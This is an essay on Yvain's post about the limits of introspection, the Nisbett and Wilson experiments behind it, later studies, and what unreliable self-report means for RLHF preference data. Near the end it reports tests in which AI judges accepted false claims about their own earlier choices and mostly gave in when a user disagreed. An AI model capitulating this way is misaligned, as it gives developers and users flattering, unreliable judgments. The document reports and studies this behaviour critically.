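# Yvain's "The Limits of Introspection" and the Unreliability of Self-Report

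## What the post claims and the experiments behind it

*The limits of introspection* is a short essay about how well people know their own minds. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander published it under the name Yvain on 16 July 2011 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and its failures. He argues that when people explain why they did something, they are guessing at the cause rather than observing it by introspection. Almost all his evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review article by the University of Michigan psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which gathers older experiments and adds several small ones of their own.

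The essay belongs to a series that Yvain opened with *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). There he imagines a robot that rolls forward, scans the scene with a camera and fires a laser at anything blue. An onlooker would say its goal is to rid the world of blue. But in front of a hologram projector, the robot keeps firing at the blue hologram and ignores the grey projector that makes it. With a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it shoots yellow things and does nothing about the lens. Yvain concludes that the robot only follows a program and that the onlooker has read a goal into its behaviour. He adds that a robot with human-level intelligence but no view of its own code could learn about itself only by watching what it did, and might make the same mistake. The series then applies this idea to people. By mid-July Yvain had argued that we make up goals for other people as we go along, and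 had suggested that we do the same for ourselves. He wrote the essay of 16 July to supply evidence for that suggestion.

A self-report is what a person says about their own states, preferences or reasons. Introspection is one possible source of such a report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes it as a way of learning about one's own present or very recent mental states, and contrasts it with methods that work on anybody's mind, such as reading psychology or noting patterns in past behaviour. If introspection exists, a person can use it only on their own mind. A self-report can be true without resting on introspection. A man who says he is irritable because he slept badly may be right, but his wife could have reached the same conclusion. Confabulation is sincerely giving a false explanation of oneself without noticing that it is made up, whereas a liar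 knows the explanation is false.

Yvain sums up his thesis as "people guess, and sometimes they get lucky". In the fuller version, which he takes from Nisbett and Wilson, people consult their prior beliefs about what usually causes what (their causal theories) and report whichever cause seems plausible. The report is right if the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. At the end of the essay, he goes further and writes that people's guesses about themselves are no better than an outside observer's, and that our "introspected" goals and preferences come from the same machinery we use to infer other people's. This claim covers what people want as well as why they act, and it needs more support than the thesis about causes.

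### The experiments

In most of the studies, the experimenters change something for one group of people but not for another, so a difference in behaviour between the groups shows that the change mattered. They then ask people why they behaved as they did and check whether they mention the change.

In one of their own studies, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 male psychology students memorise a list of word pairs, some of which were chosen to influence a later answer. Learning "ocean–moon", for example, was meant to make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight such cues worked, and on average they doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother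 used it, or that they liked the box.

When asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the words had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that these students had noticed anything. For each target word, they estimated how many students the cue had really influenced by subtracting the number of uncued students who gave the word from the number of cued students who did. They then divided the number of students who reported an influence by that estimate. If reports matched influence, the result would be 100%. The eight results ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody noticed a cue that was working, and for others, many more students reported an influence than the cue had probably affected. But the sample was small for this purpose. With an average gain of ten percentage points among 81 students, a typical estimate rested on eight people at most, so the ratios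 should vary widely whatever the students knew.

Yvain's retelling makes an important change to this study's task. In his version, students are asked "What's your favorite detergent?", and those who deny any influence keep insisting that Tide really is their favourite. The actual task was word association, and the students only had to name a detergent. The study is therefore about why a word came to mind, and it cannot show that anyone was mistaken about what they liked.

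The clothing studies come closer to preferences. Posing as consumer researchers in shops, the experimenters asked passers-by which of four garments was the best quality, and then why they had chosen it. One study used four different nightgowns and 378 people, and the other used four identical pairs of nylon stockings and 52 people. In both, shoppers chose the garment at the right-hand end far more often than chance would predict, and they preferred the rightmost stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected them, usually with "a worried glance" suggesting they thought they had misheard or were talking to a madman. Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident while trying, without success, to sway people with the smell of the garments. They are not sure why position matters.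 Perhaps shoppers are in the habit of looking at everything before they choose, which favours what they see last.

Yvain merges the two studies. He describes "different articles of clothing" but attaches the four-to-one ratio, which comes from the study of identical stockings. This omits the detail that best supports his argument, which is that the stockings were identical. A shopper who praised the weave of one pair over the three others had to be wrong, whereas a woman who picked a nightgown for its fabric may have been partly right, because the nightgowns differed. Nisbett and Wilson concede that shoppers may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. That would explain the denials, but it explains less well the reasons shoppers gave before anyone mentioned position.

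In an older experiment, from 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier tested people's explanations of how they solved a problem. He hung two cords from the ceiling of a room with poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found three solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, and after each one Maier told them to do it a different way. Most could not find the fourth, which was to tie a weight to one cord, swing it like a pendulum and catch it while holding the other. After several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords in motion as he wandered about the room. Subjects typically found the pendulum solution within 45 seconds.

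Maier immediately asked people how they had come up with the idea. They said that it had just dawned on them, or that it was the only thing left to try. A psychology professor described thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees. When Maier kept questioning them, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

Yvain's summary leaves out the rest of the experiment, which supports his case more strongly. Maier had also found that twirling a weight on a cord did not help subjects solve the problem. He gave some subjects this useless hint before the real one, the moving cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped. This casts doubt even on the third of subjects who had named the right cue, since they may have named it only because no other cue seemed more plausible.

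The last of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies that Yvain describes involved a college teacher with a European accent. Half the subjects watched an interview in which he was warm and enthusiastic, and half watched one in which he played a rigid man who distrusted his students. Everyone rated his likeability, appearance, mannerisms and accent, the last three of which were essentially the same in both versions. Most of the first group found these three traits attractive, while most of the second found them irritating. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a general impression of someone affects judgments of particular traits. Both groups firmly denied that how much they liked the man had affected their ratings of these traits. Those who had seen the cold version reversed cause and effect, asserting that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less.

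In Yvain's account, both groups get cause and effect backwards, and the people who liked the teacher cite the same accent as part of the reason. Nisbett and Wilson report that this group denied any influence in either direction. The main result survives this correction, since neither group noticed the halo effect. As far as anyone can tell, the accent did irritate the subjects who disliked the teacher, but they were mistaken about where the irritation came from.

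Yvain had thinner material for the remaining three experiments. In 1966 Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. They told some subjects beforehand that a pill, which was actually inert, would cause palpitations, trembling and irregular breathing. These subjects could blame the pill for symptoms the shocks produced, and they took four times as much current as subjects who had only the shocks to blame. In unpublished interviews, only 3 of 12 said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When pressed for an explanation, a typical subject said he used to build radios at 13 or 14 and had maybe got used to shocks. Yvain quotes a tidied version of this answer, without its opening words, "Gee, I don't really know," as an example of a fabricated reason. With those words restored, the subject appears to have known he was guessing, and "confabulation"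 seems too strong a word.

The insect study, by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues, concerns cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having done something unpleasant without a good enough reason. According to the theory, people relieve it by deciding that the thing was not so bad. As Yvain tells it, a polite experimenter asked one group to eat an insect and a surly one asked another, and only those who ate it for the surly one said they liked it. He seems to have found this design elsewhere, because Nisbett and Wilson do not describe it. They print a letter in which Zimbardo recalls that a typical explanation "would have been" that eating a grasshopper was no big deal. Yvain adds that the insect-eaters, on hearing the theory, thought it probably applied to other subjects but not to them. That reaction comes from a different letter, in which Elliot Aronson describes subjects in his 1959 study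 of how a severe initiation affects people's liking for the group they join. Both letters date from 1975, so the evidence is what two researchers remembered their subjects saying many years before.

Bibb Latané and John Darley's work on bystanders, published in 1970, is better supported. The more people overhear what sounds like an epileptic seizure in the next room, the less likely any one of them is to go and help. Yvain writes that subjects gave many reasons for not helping but didn't mention the presence of others. The original finding is stronger, because Latané and Darley asked their subjects directly, in every way they could think of, whether the other people had made any difference, and the subjects persistently denied it. Embarrassment may have contributed to these denials, since few people would want to admit that something so trivial decided whether they helped someone in distress.

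### What the post leaves out

Nisbett and Wilson say they chose the situations in their own studies largely because they expected subjects to be wrong about them. The experiments are therefore not a fair sample of everyday self-explanation. They can show that people are sometimes badly wrong about their reasons, but not how often. Yvain does not mention how the situations were chosen, so a reader of *The limits of introspection* could easily assume the sample is fair.

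Yvain also omits that the attempt to pick such situations mostly failed. Most of the things Nisbett and Wilson expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did influence people. Their predictions were generally no more accurate than the subjects' reports. This makes it harder to accuse them of rigging the experiments. It also makes the subjects' performance look less strange, because even two professional psychologists who had designed the experiments could not reliably foresee the influences the subjects missed.

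Yvain also doesn't mention the studies in which people made the opposite error and reported an influence that was not there. In one, 90 students watched a short documentary. Some watched it while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and others saw it out of focus. Neither the noise nor the poor focus had any detectable effect on how they rated the film, yet 55% of the students who had heard the saw said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. Most of the students who saw the film out of focus correctly said that this had made no difference, and only 27% said it had lowered a rating. Nisbett and Wilson call this second result the one demonstration of reasonably good accuracy in their own studies.

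Yvain also omits a qualification that bears on the post's thesis. The post concludes that people "do not have introspective awareness" of the processes behind their behaviour, but Nisbett and Wilson write that their studies do not suffice to show that people could never be accurate about them. To test that, an experimenter would have to interrupt a mental process while it was going on, warn people to attend to it, or coach them in introspecting. The studies do indicate that any access people have is too weak to yield accurate reports on the role of a particular stimulus, even seconds or minutes later.

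LessWrong readers soon disagreed over which of these positions Yvain held. In August 2011 a swimming instructor published *Teaching Introspection* on the site, which compares untrained people to novice swimmers who cannot tell what their feet are doing, and asks whether coaching might help. One commenter objected that the post missed Yvain's point that introspection is "literally impossible". Others had understood Yvain to say only that people are worse at it than they expect, and the commenter later admitted to exaggerating. The 1977 evidence fits the milder reading. Nisbett and Wilson wrote that settling the matter would require, among other things, coaching people to introspect, which they did not try.

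### Yvain's replies in the comments

Readers asked Yvain where he had found so many studies and why most of them were decades old. He answered that he had been "lazy enough" to take all but one or two from a single review, Nisbett and Wilson's. He added that, as far as he knew, later research had confirmed the same points, but he cited none of it. The post therefore has much less independent support than its list of names and dates suggests. Where Nisbett and Wilson relied on letters and unpublished interviews, the reader gets the results at third hand. One commenter who looked up the shock experiment also doubted that its statistics supported the conclusion.

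Another reader asked whether there was research on how to get a more accurate picture of one's true preferences. The reply was "I don't think there are true preferences." People have different tendencies in different situations, and "preference" is what we call the pattern when we sort these tendencies afterwards. Someone who eats dinner at six every day can say that he prefers to eat at six, but a stable preference for six o'clock doesn't cause him to do it each day. The reply is almost certainly Yvain's own. Its writer promised to explain later how one might salvage preferences as "tendencies in reflective equilibrium", and Yvain went on to publish a post with that title in the same series.

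In *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium* (2011), Yvain imagines Bob, who thinks ten years in prison is fair for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Later, having forgotten that question, Bob thinks five years is fair for a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. One could write an equation that fits both answers and call it Bob's preference, but Bob would be horrified to see it. If he saw his two answers side by side, he would probably say he had been prejudiced and change them. So Yvain prefers to say that Bob has several tendencies, including one towards fairness and one towards consistency, which he can weigh against each other and revise. A tendency that survives this process is in reflective equilibrium, and Yvain writes that it is "about as close to a preference as you're going to get".

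The experiments in the earlier post give this view only slight support. The strongest support comes from the stocking experiment. Many shoppers would presumably have favoured a different pair if the interviewer had rearranged the table, so their choice did not come from a lasting preference among the four. But the pairs were identical, so nobody had a reason to form a lasting preference. Yvain describes the shoppers as guessing wrong about "what preferences caused the choice", and so treats a mistake about why they chose as a mistake about what they prefer. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish the two. They cite experiments in which people failed to report a change in their attitudes, but they also grant that a person generally knows more than any observer about his own emotions, evaluations and plans.

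## Where self-explanations come from and how accurate they are

Before 1977, several cognitive psychologists had proposed that people are conscious of the results of their thinking but not of the thinking itself. Nisbett and Wilson agreed, but saw that this did not explain why people can sometimes give reasons for those results. A man asked how he came up with his mother's maiden name will probably say that it just came to him, but if asked why he likes a colleague, he will readily give reasons. If he cannot observe the process in either case, his reasons must come from somewhere else.

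### Causal theories

Nisbett and Wilson trace self-explanations to causal theories. A person judges which cause would be plausible instead of searching his memory for the process itself. For example, someone might say he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect he asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, settled on the guests, and then quickly checked that his six worst enemies were not in the room, which is the only step that uses information an outsider lacks.

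People get the causal theories behind these judgments from several sources. Some are explicit rules, as when a driver says he stopped because the light was changing. Others are assumptions people pick up from their culture, such as that a ballplayer endorses an aftershave because the company pays him. Others come from experience, as a golfer may notice that he is grouchy whenever he plays badly. But experiments show that people often see correlations they expect and miss strong ones they don't. Without any of these sources, people choose a cause that resembles the effect. This would explain why Maier's subjects credited the useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. The solution was to make a pendulum by tying a weight to a cord, and the twirling weight looks more like that than a moving cord does.

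A causal theory can be true in general and still give the wrong answer in a particular case. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and few other causes seem plausible. If a stranger walks up to someone, hits him and leaves, the victim will know why he dislikes the stranger. Reports should be worse after a delay, when people may have forgotten the real cause. They should also be worse when the cause is something that failed to happen, such as a friendly gesture, or when it seems too small for its effect. Insomniacs Nisbett interviewed blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked overheated rooms and smoking before bed.

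Training can make reports more accurate. Clinical psychologists and stockbrokers can say, at least roughly, how much weight they give to different test scores or financial indicators. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to the formal rules these professionals have learned. They suggest testing the explanation by asking a stockbroker what weights the broker in the next office uses. If his answer about the other broker predicts his own decisions as well as his self-report does, the self-report is no evidence of introspection.

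### Content and process

Nisbett and Wilson apply this account to process, meaning how a thought, feeling or preference came about. They are much less sceptical about people's reports of content, the thought, feeling or preference itself. Content also includes a person's current sensations, focus of attention, emotions, evaluations and plans. Nisbett and Wilson think knowing these things helps create the illusion that he can also observe the process. An acquaintance told them he knew exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But this was an intermediate result, and it didn't explain how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

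Knowing the content can also help a person identify a cause. Someone who knows he has always hated being slapped on the back can explain his reaction to a back-slapper better than an observer could. Nisbett and Wilson accept that such cases exist but suspect they are rare.

People may know their current opinion without knowing that it has changed. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Goethals and Reckman put high school students into discussions about busing pupils to integrate schools. A persuasive student working for the experimenters argued against whatever view the group held, and most of the students who had favoured busing came to oppose it. Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, those who had favoured busing remembered having opposed it. In *The Unreliability of Naive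 Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people often misjudge even their current experience, such as their present visual experience, as well as not knowing the causes of their choices, such as why they chose a pair of socks.

The boundary between content and process is hard to draw. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), a reply to Nisbett and Wilson, the psychologists Smith and Miller object that the original paper never defines the processes people supposedly cannot report. *In Search of Introspection* (1983), MacCoun's master's thesis reviewing the dispute, explains that this matters because no result can count against the theory if its defenders can call every accurate report a report of content and every inaccurate one a failure to report process. Nisbett and Lee Ross later asked a narrower question, which an experiment can answer without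 settling where content ends: whether a person knows that a particular response depends on a particular feature of the situation.

*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article in *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics who cite the stocking study confuse the causes of a decision with the decision process itself, and confuse introspection with reasoning or looking back. This is a fair point about what the study can show, because a shopper might accurately describe comparing the four pairs and settling on the last without knowing that its position had influenced her. But the shoppers were asked why they chose, and Yvain's thesis is about answers to that kind of question. If they praised one pair for qualities that all four shared, they still failed to explain their choice.

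### The observer test

If people explain their own behaviour using causal theories from their culture, an outsider who shares that culture should be able to explain it about as well as they can. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving women a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They independently varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic she would be to clients' problems, how intelligent she was and how flexible she would be. They then said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file estimated the same influences from one-line descriptions.

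Nisbett and Bellows took a fact's true effect on each rating as the difference between the average ratings given by women who had read the fact and by women who had not. They then correlated these effects with the average reports.

| Rating | Subjects' reports and true effects | Subjects' reports and observers' estimates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
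| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The observers' estimates for intelligence correlated .98 with the true effects, but their estimates for the other three ratings were about as inaccurate as the subjects'. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted this pattern, because the culture's ideas about what indicates intelligence are clearer than its ideas about what makes someone likeable. They concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has a general description of the situation. By this observer test, even the subjects' .94 correlation for intelligence is not evidence of introspection.

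Each of these correlations rests on only five points, one for each fact. If the five facts were a random sample of possible facts, a correlation of .14 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.85 to .91, and the .94 with anything above about .34. The agreement between subjects and observers is more persuasive because it recurs across all four ratings. They also agreed when they were wrong, so they were probably relying on the same beliefs. If they had both been right, they could have reached the correct answers in different ways.

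Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the experiment with 96 business students, three facts and the same four kinds of rating. Half the students were told to form an impression of the applicant, and their reports correlated with the true effects at only .25. The other half were told to memorise the details, and their reports correlated at .97. The two groups' reports were similar, however, correlating at .85 with each other, so the memorisers do not seem to have been better at introspection. Beauvois and Cambon suggest that the memorisers had formed no impression while reading, and so used their causal theories to make the ratings as well as to explain them. Each of these correlations rests on only twelve points.

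The observer test has a weakness when subjects and observers tie. John Adair and Barry Spinner argue in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that similarity between the two groups is a confounded measure of whether subjects have access to their own thinking. A subject might know by introspection that the applicant's credentials had impressed her, while an observer guessed it from general knowledge. A tie therefore neither shows introspection nor rules it out. A clear win for the subjects would be more informative, provided they had no other private information to explain it.

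### What group averages hide

An experiment can show that a cue influenced a group without showing which members it influenced. Suppose that 10 in 100 people name Tide without a cue, and 20 in 100 after learning the word pair "ocean–moon". About half of those 20 would have named Tide anyway, but nobody can tell which ones. A student who said his mother used Tide may have been one of them, and his explanation may have been correct. Even if the cue did make the difference for him, his mother's habits may have mattered too. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their subjects may often have been right to think some other cause was more important.

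Their "awareness ratio", which compares reported with estimated influence, does not solve this problem. A ratio of 100% is consistent with perfect self-knowledge, but it would also result if ten students reported an influence and the cue had actually worked on ten others. A ratio well above 100% does imply that some reports were false, as long as the estimate is sound.

A commenter on *The limits of introspection* made a similar objection to the shock experiment, in which 3 of 12 subjects said they had blamed the pill for their symptoms. The pill might have affected only those three, in which case all 12 reported correctly and the group's average could still have risen. This is unlikely, because to raise the average of all 12 to four times the normal current on their own, the three would each have had to take about 13 times the normal current. But the pill might have affected six subjects,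 half of whom noticed. Nisbett and Wilson give no individual figures that would rule this out.

Smith and Miller raised the same problem about the job-applicant study and reanalysed its data. As MacCoun describes it, they compared each woman's ratings with her own reports and found small but significant correlations. Women who said a fact had influenced them tended to give above-average ratings on that item. This is compatible with the near-zero correlations for the group. If everyone misjudges the usual effect of spilled coffee in the same way, the group's average report will be wrong, but the women most affected by the coffee may still know that it affected them more than it affected other women. Smith and Miller took the result as clear evidence of access to mental processes, but that seems too strong, because each woman knew the rating she had just given and could have worked backwards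 from it.

Other critics also said that the original designs made the subjects' task unfair. Each subject saw only one version of the situation, and even the experimenters had to compare versions to detect an effect. Nisbett and Ross replied that people face the same limit in everyday life, where they meet a warm teacher or a cold one but never the same man in both forms. Later studies covered many cases per person and analysed each person separately, with mixed results. Wright and Rip had high school students and their parents rank 32 imaginary colleges, and found that people described their own priorities better than their relatives did. Weiss and Brown had women record their moods and possible influences on them every day for two months. The women's later explanations differed greatly from the influences a statistical analysis found, and observers gave almost the same explanations as the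 women.

### Whether the effects are real

A subject who denies an influence is right if the influence never existed. This possibility matters most for the studies of cognitive dissonance and misattribution, which supply two of Yvain's examples, the grasshopper and the shocks. Nisbett and Wilson also rely on a 1970 study in which Michael Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs an inert pill. Those who expected the pill to arouse them reported falling asleep 28% faster, supposedly because they blamed it for their restlessness. Those who expected it to relax them took 42% longer. Nearly all the insomniacs insisted that they forgot about the pill after taking it, and they credited the change to things like a finished exam or trouble with a girlfriend.

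Nisbett and Wilson argue that such answers are wrong even if misattribution is the wrong explanation, because something about the instructions must have caused the difference. But that assumes the difference was not due to chance. When Kellogg and Baron repeated the insomnia study in 1975, they found the reverse: people who expected the pill to arouse them took longer to fall asleep. Because the two studies conflict, it is unclear whether the insomniacs in the first study were wrong to dismiss the pill as a cause.

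Dissonance research has a similar problem. Dissonance theory predicts that when people write an essay against their own views, those who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than those who feel they have no choice. In 2024 a team led by David Vaidis and Willem Sleegers tested this with nearly 4,900 people in 39 laboratories and found that freedom to refuse made no significant difference. People who freely wrote against their own views did end up with different attitudes from people who wrote on a neutral topic, so the essay may have had some effect, but the experiment did not support dissonance theory's explanation for it. A participant who denied that having a choice had changed his mind could well have been right. The bystander effect has stronger support. A 2011 meta-analysis led by Peter Fischer, covering more than 7,700 people, found that people are less likely to help when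 bystanders are present, though the effect is smaller in dangerous emergencies. Subjects who denied that bystanders affect people in general were therefore wrong, though some may have been right about themselves.

### Reports made during a task

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that the accuracy of a report depends on whether the person ever attended to the information it requires. In their model, people who think aloud put into words what is currently in short-term memory. People who answer questions later have to retrieve that information, and will have forgotten much of it. If they never attended to it, they can only infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon think this explains the inaccurate reports that Nisbett and Wilson collected.

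They also suggest judging a report by how hard it would be to invent. Suppose an experimenter asks a person whether he solved a problem by breaking it into smaller goals. A simple yes proves little, because he could say it without remembering anything. If he immediately names specific goals that suit the problem and match his other behaviour, he is probably remembering them.

This is a good reason to record people's thoughts as they work, but thinking aloud would not have revealed the influence of the stockings' position if the shoppers never paid attention to it. MacCoun tested whether attention improves people's explanations of their social judgments. He had people evaluate 32 descriptions of strangers, asking some to think aloud, telling others to pay close attention, and giving the rest no special instructions. Their reports were more accurate than chance, but accuracy did not differ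 significantly between the groups.

By the late 1980s the debate had stalled. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) quote the psychologist Peter White, who judged Nisbett and Wilson's proposal "at present untestable" and thought that refining the tests would probably be an empty exercise. Johansson and colleagues disagreed and proposed a better way to study false explanations, using choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the option they rejected.

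### A stronger test of ordinary choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) returned to the observer test with better measurements. In three of their five studies, people made 100 choices, each between two rental homes or two films. A table described the options by nine attributes, such as a home's size and kitchen quality or a film's plot and dialogue. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they chose, but did not warn them that they would have to explain it. Afterwards, participants said how much each attribute had mattered and whether they had used any of three shortcuts: relying on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, or noting only which option was better on each attribute.

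Morris and colleagues then fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to estimate the real weights and shortcuts. Only about 40% of participants weighed all the attributes and added them up, though older research had assumed that everyone does. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was .80 and .86 in the two studies of homes and .57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still .75 and .82. People were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% identified the correct combination, compared with about 17% by chance.

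In two further studies, observers saw all the choices that one of these participants had made and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. These observers had far more information than those in the job-applicant study, who had only brief descriptions, but they were still less accurate than the participants. The participants' average correlation was .17 higher than the observers' for homes and .25 higher for films, which puts the observers at about .63 and .32. Participants were also 24 to 35% more likely than observers to identify the correct method.

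Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for the home choices. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of .44 for the weights, and only three predicted one as high as .80. Their average prediction for the method, 36% correct, was almost exactly right.

These results contradict Yvain's claim that people's guesses about themselves are no better than an outsider's, at least for this kind of choice. They do not prove that participants used introspection, because participants may have had other private information. Someone who remembers hating a small flat, for example, has a reason to think that size matters to her that an observer lacks. Morris and colleagues consider this unlikely to explain the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically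 similar to the participant. But the researchers accept that the question is still open, and propose testing whether people can report the effect of a subtle visual cue that alters their choices.

No such cue was part of these studies. The attributes were in plain view, and people had been told to watch how they chose, so the conditions were close to those under which Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports. The studies therefore don't test whether people can report the position effect or similar hidden influences. The weights are also partly mental content, since someone who says size mattered more than the kitchen is both explaining a choice and saying what they value in a home. Nisbett and Wilson had already granted that people know their own evaluations better than observers do.

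## What unreliable self-report means for human preference data

Companies that train language models depend more on people's evaluations than on their explanations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, and picks the better one. Developers use these choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. Developers now also train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that human preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

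Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If rA and rB are the scores of responses A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

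This procedure assumes that annotators have preferences and that their choices reveal them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both assumptions often fail. They cite Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their later answers to the same questions, as if many had no opinion and answered anyway. In other cases, people construct a preference when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. If annotators do this, their labels reflect the wording, the layout and the alternatives on offer as well as their values. Yvain's doubt that people have "true preferences" would then be a practical problem for anyone training a reward model.

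### Swapped choices

The experiment that introduced choice blindness seems to support this worry. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked the participant why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they noticed no more than 27%.

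Participants explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some cited features that only the face they had not chosen had. Others gave reasons that fit only their original choice, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photo they had been handed looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues could therefore identify individual explanations that had to be false, which was not possible in most of Nisbett and Wilson's studies.

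In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) applied this method to preference data. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. After four of these choices, the next page presented the rejected response alone as the worker's selection and asked for a reason. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

The reasons they wrote were more mixed than this figure suggests. Only 21% of the swaps (42 cases) produced clear confabulation, meaning a reason that fitted only the substituted response. One worker had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus, then praised the substitute, which described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate. In 69 cases, the reason matched the response the worker had really chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match either.

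People may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped each person's choice eight times. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Nine of the ten people who had reported nothing said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. In a second experiment, with faces, participants identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, so people probably do miss some swaps. But their pupils widened even at unreported swaps, which suggests they had registered something unexpected.

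### AI judges

Developers often use language models in place of human annotators, so Wu gave 15 models a similar test. Each model chose between two responses and explained why. Wu then calmly told it that it had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

This test was easier than the human one because the model's original answer was still in the conversation. When that answer gave a choice without reasons, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models almost never accepted the false claim, whether or not the original answer included reasons.

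Open disagreement had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated the model's choice, but said the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider. Among the 13 models that received the correct version of this test, the median model gave in 91% of the time. A judge that gives in this readily is no safeguard against unreliable human labels, even though giving in to an objection is not choice blindness. All 15 models are well behind the best models of late 2026, whose rates may differ.

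### Why accuracy can hide bad labels

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. Wu trained two reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 unaltered pairs. Wu estimated that the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, would halve in the smaller model with 16.3% of labels reversed and in the larger with 32.6%. Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranks in the same order as the annotators, changed little when few labels were reversed. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

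The Bradley-Terry formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the true gap between A and B is 1, so 73% of people prefer A. If 30% of labels flip at random, the share of labels favouring A becomes 0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27%, or about 59%, which implies a gap of only about 0.37. The reward model has lost almost two-thirds of the gap, but it still ranks A above B, and accuracy measures only the ranking. With unlimited data, the ranking would stay correct at any random flip rate below 50%.

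With limited data, some rankings change as well. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, the smaller model ranked about 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Since accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, roughly 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably occur between any two training runs.

Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Annotators presumably make most of their mistakes on close calls, so real errors may do more harm than random ones.

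Finally, Wu used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and scored the selections with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit over picking at random shrank as the flip rate rose. It disappeared at 50%, as expected, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information.

### What an undetected swap implies

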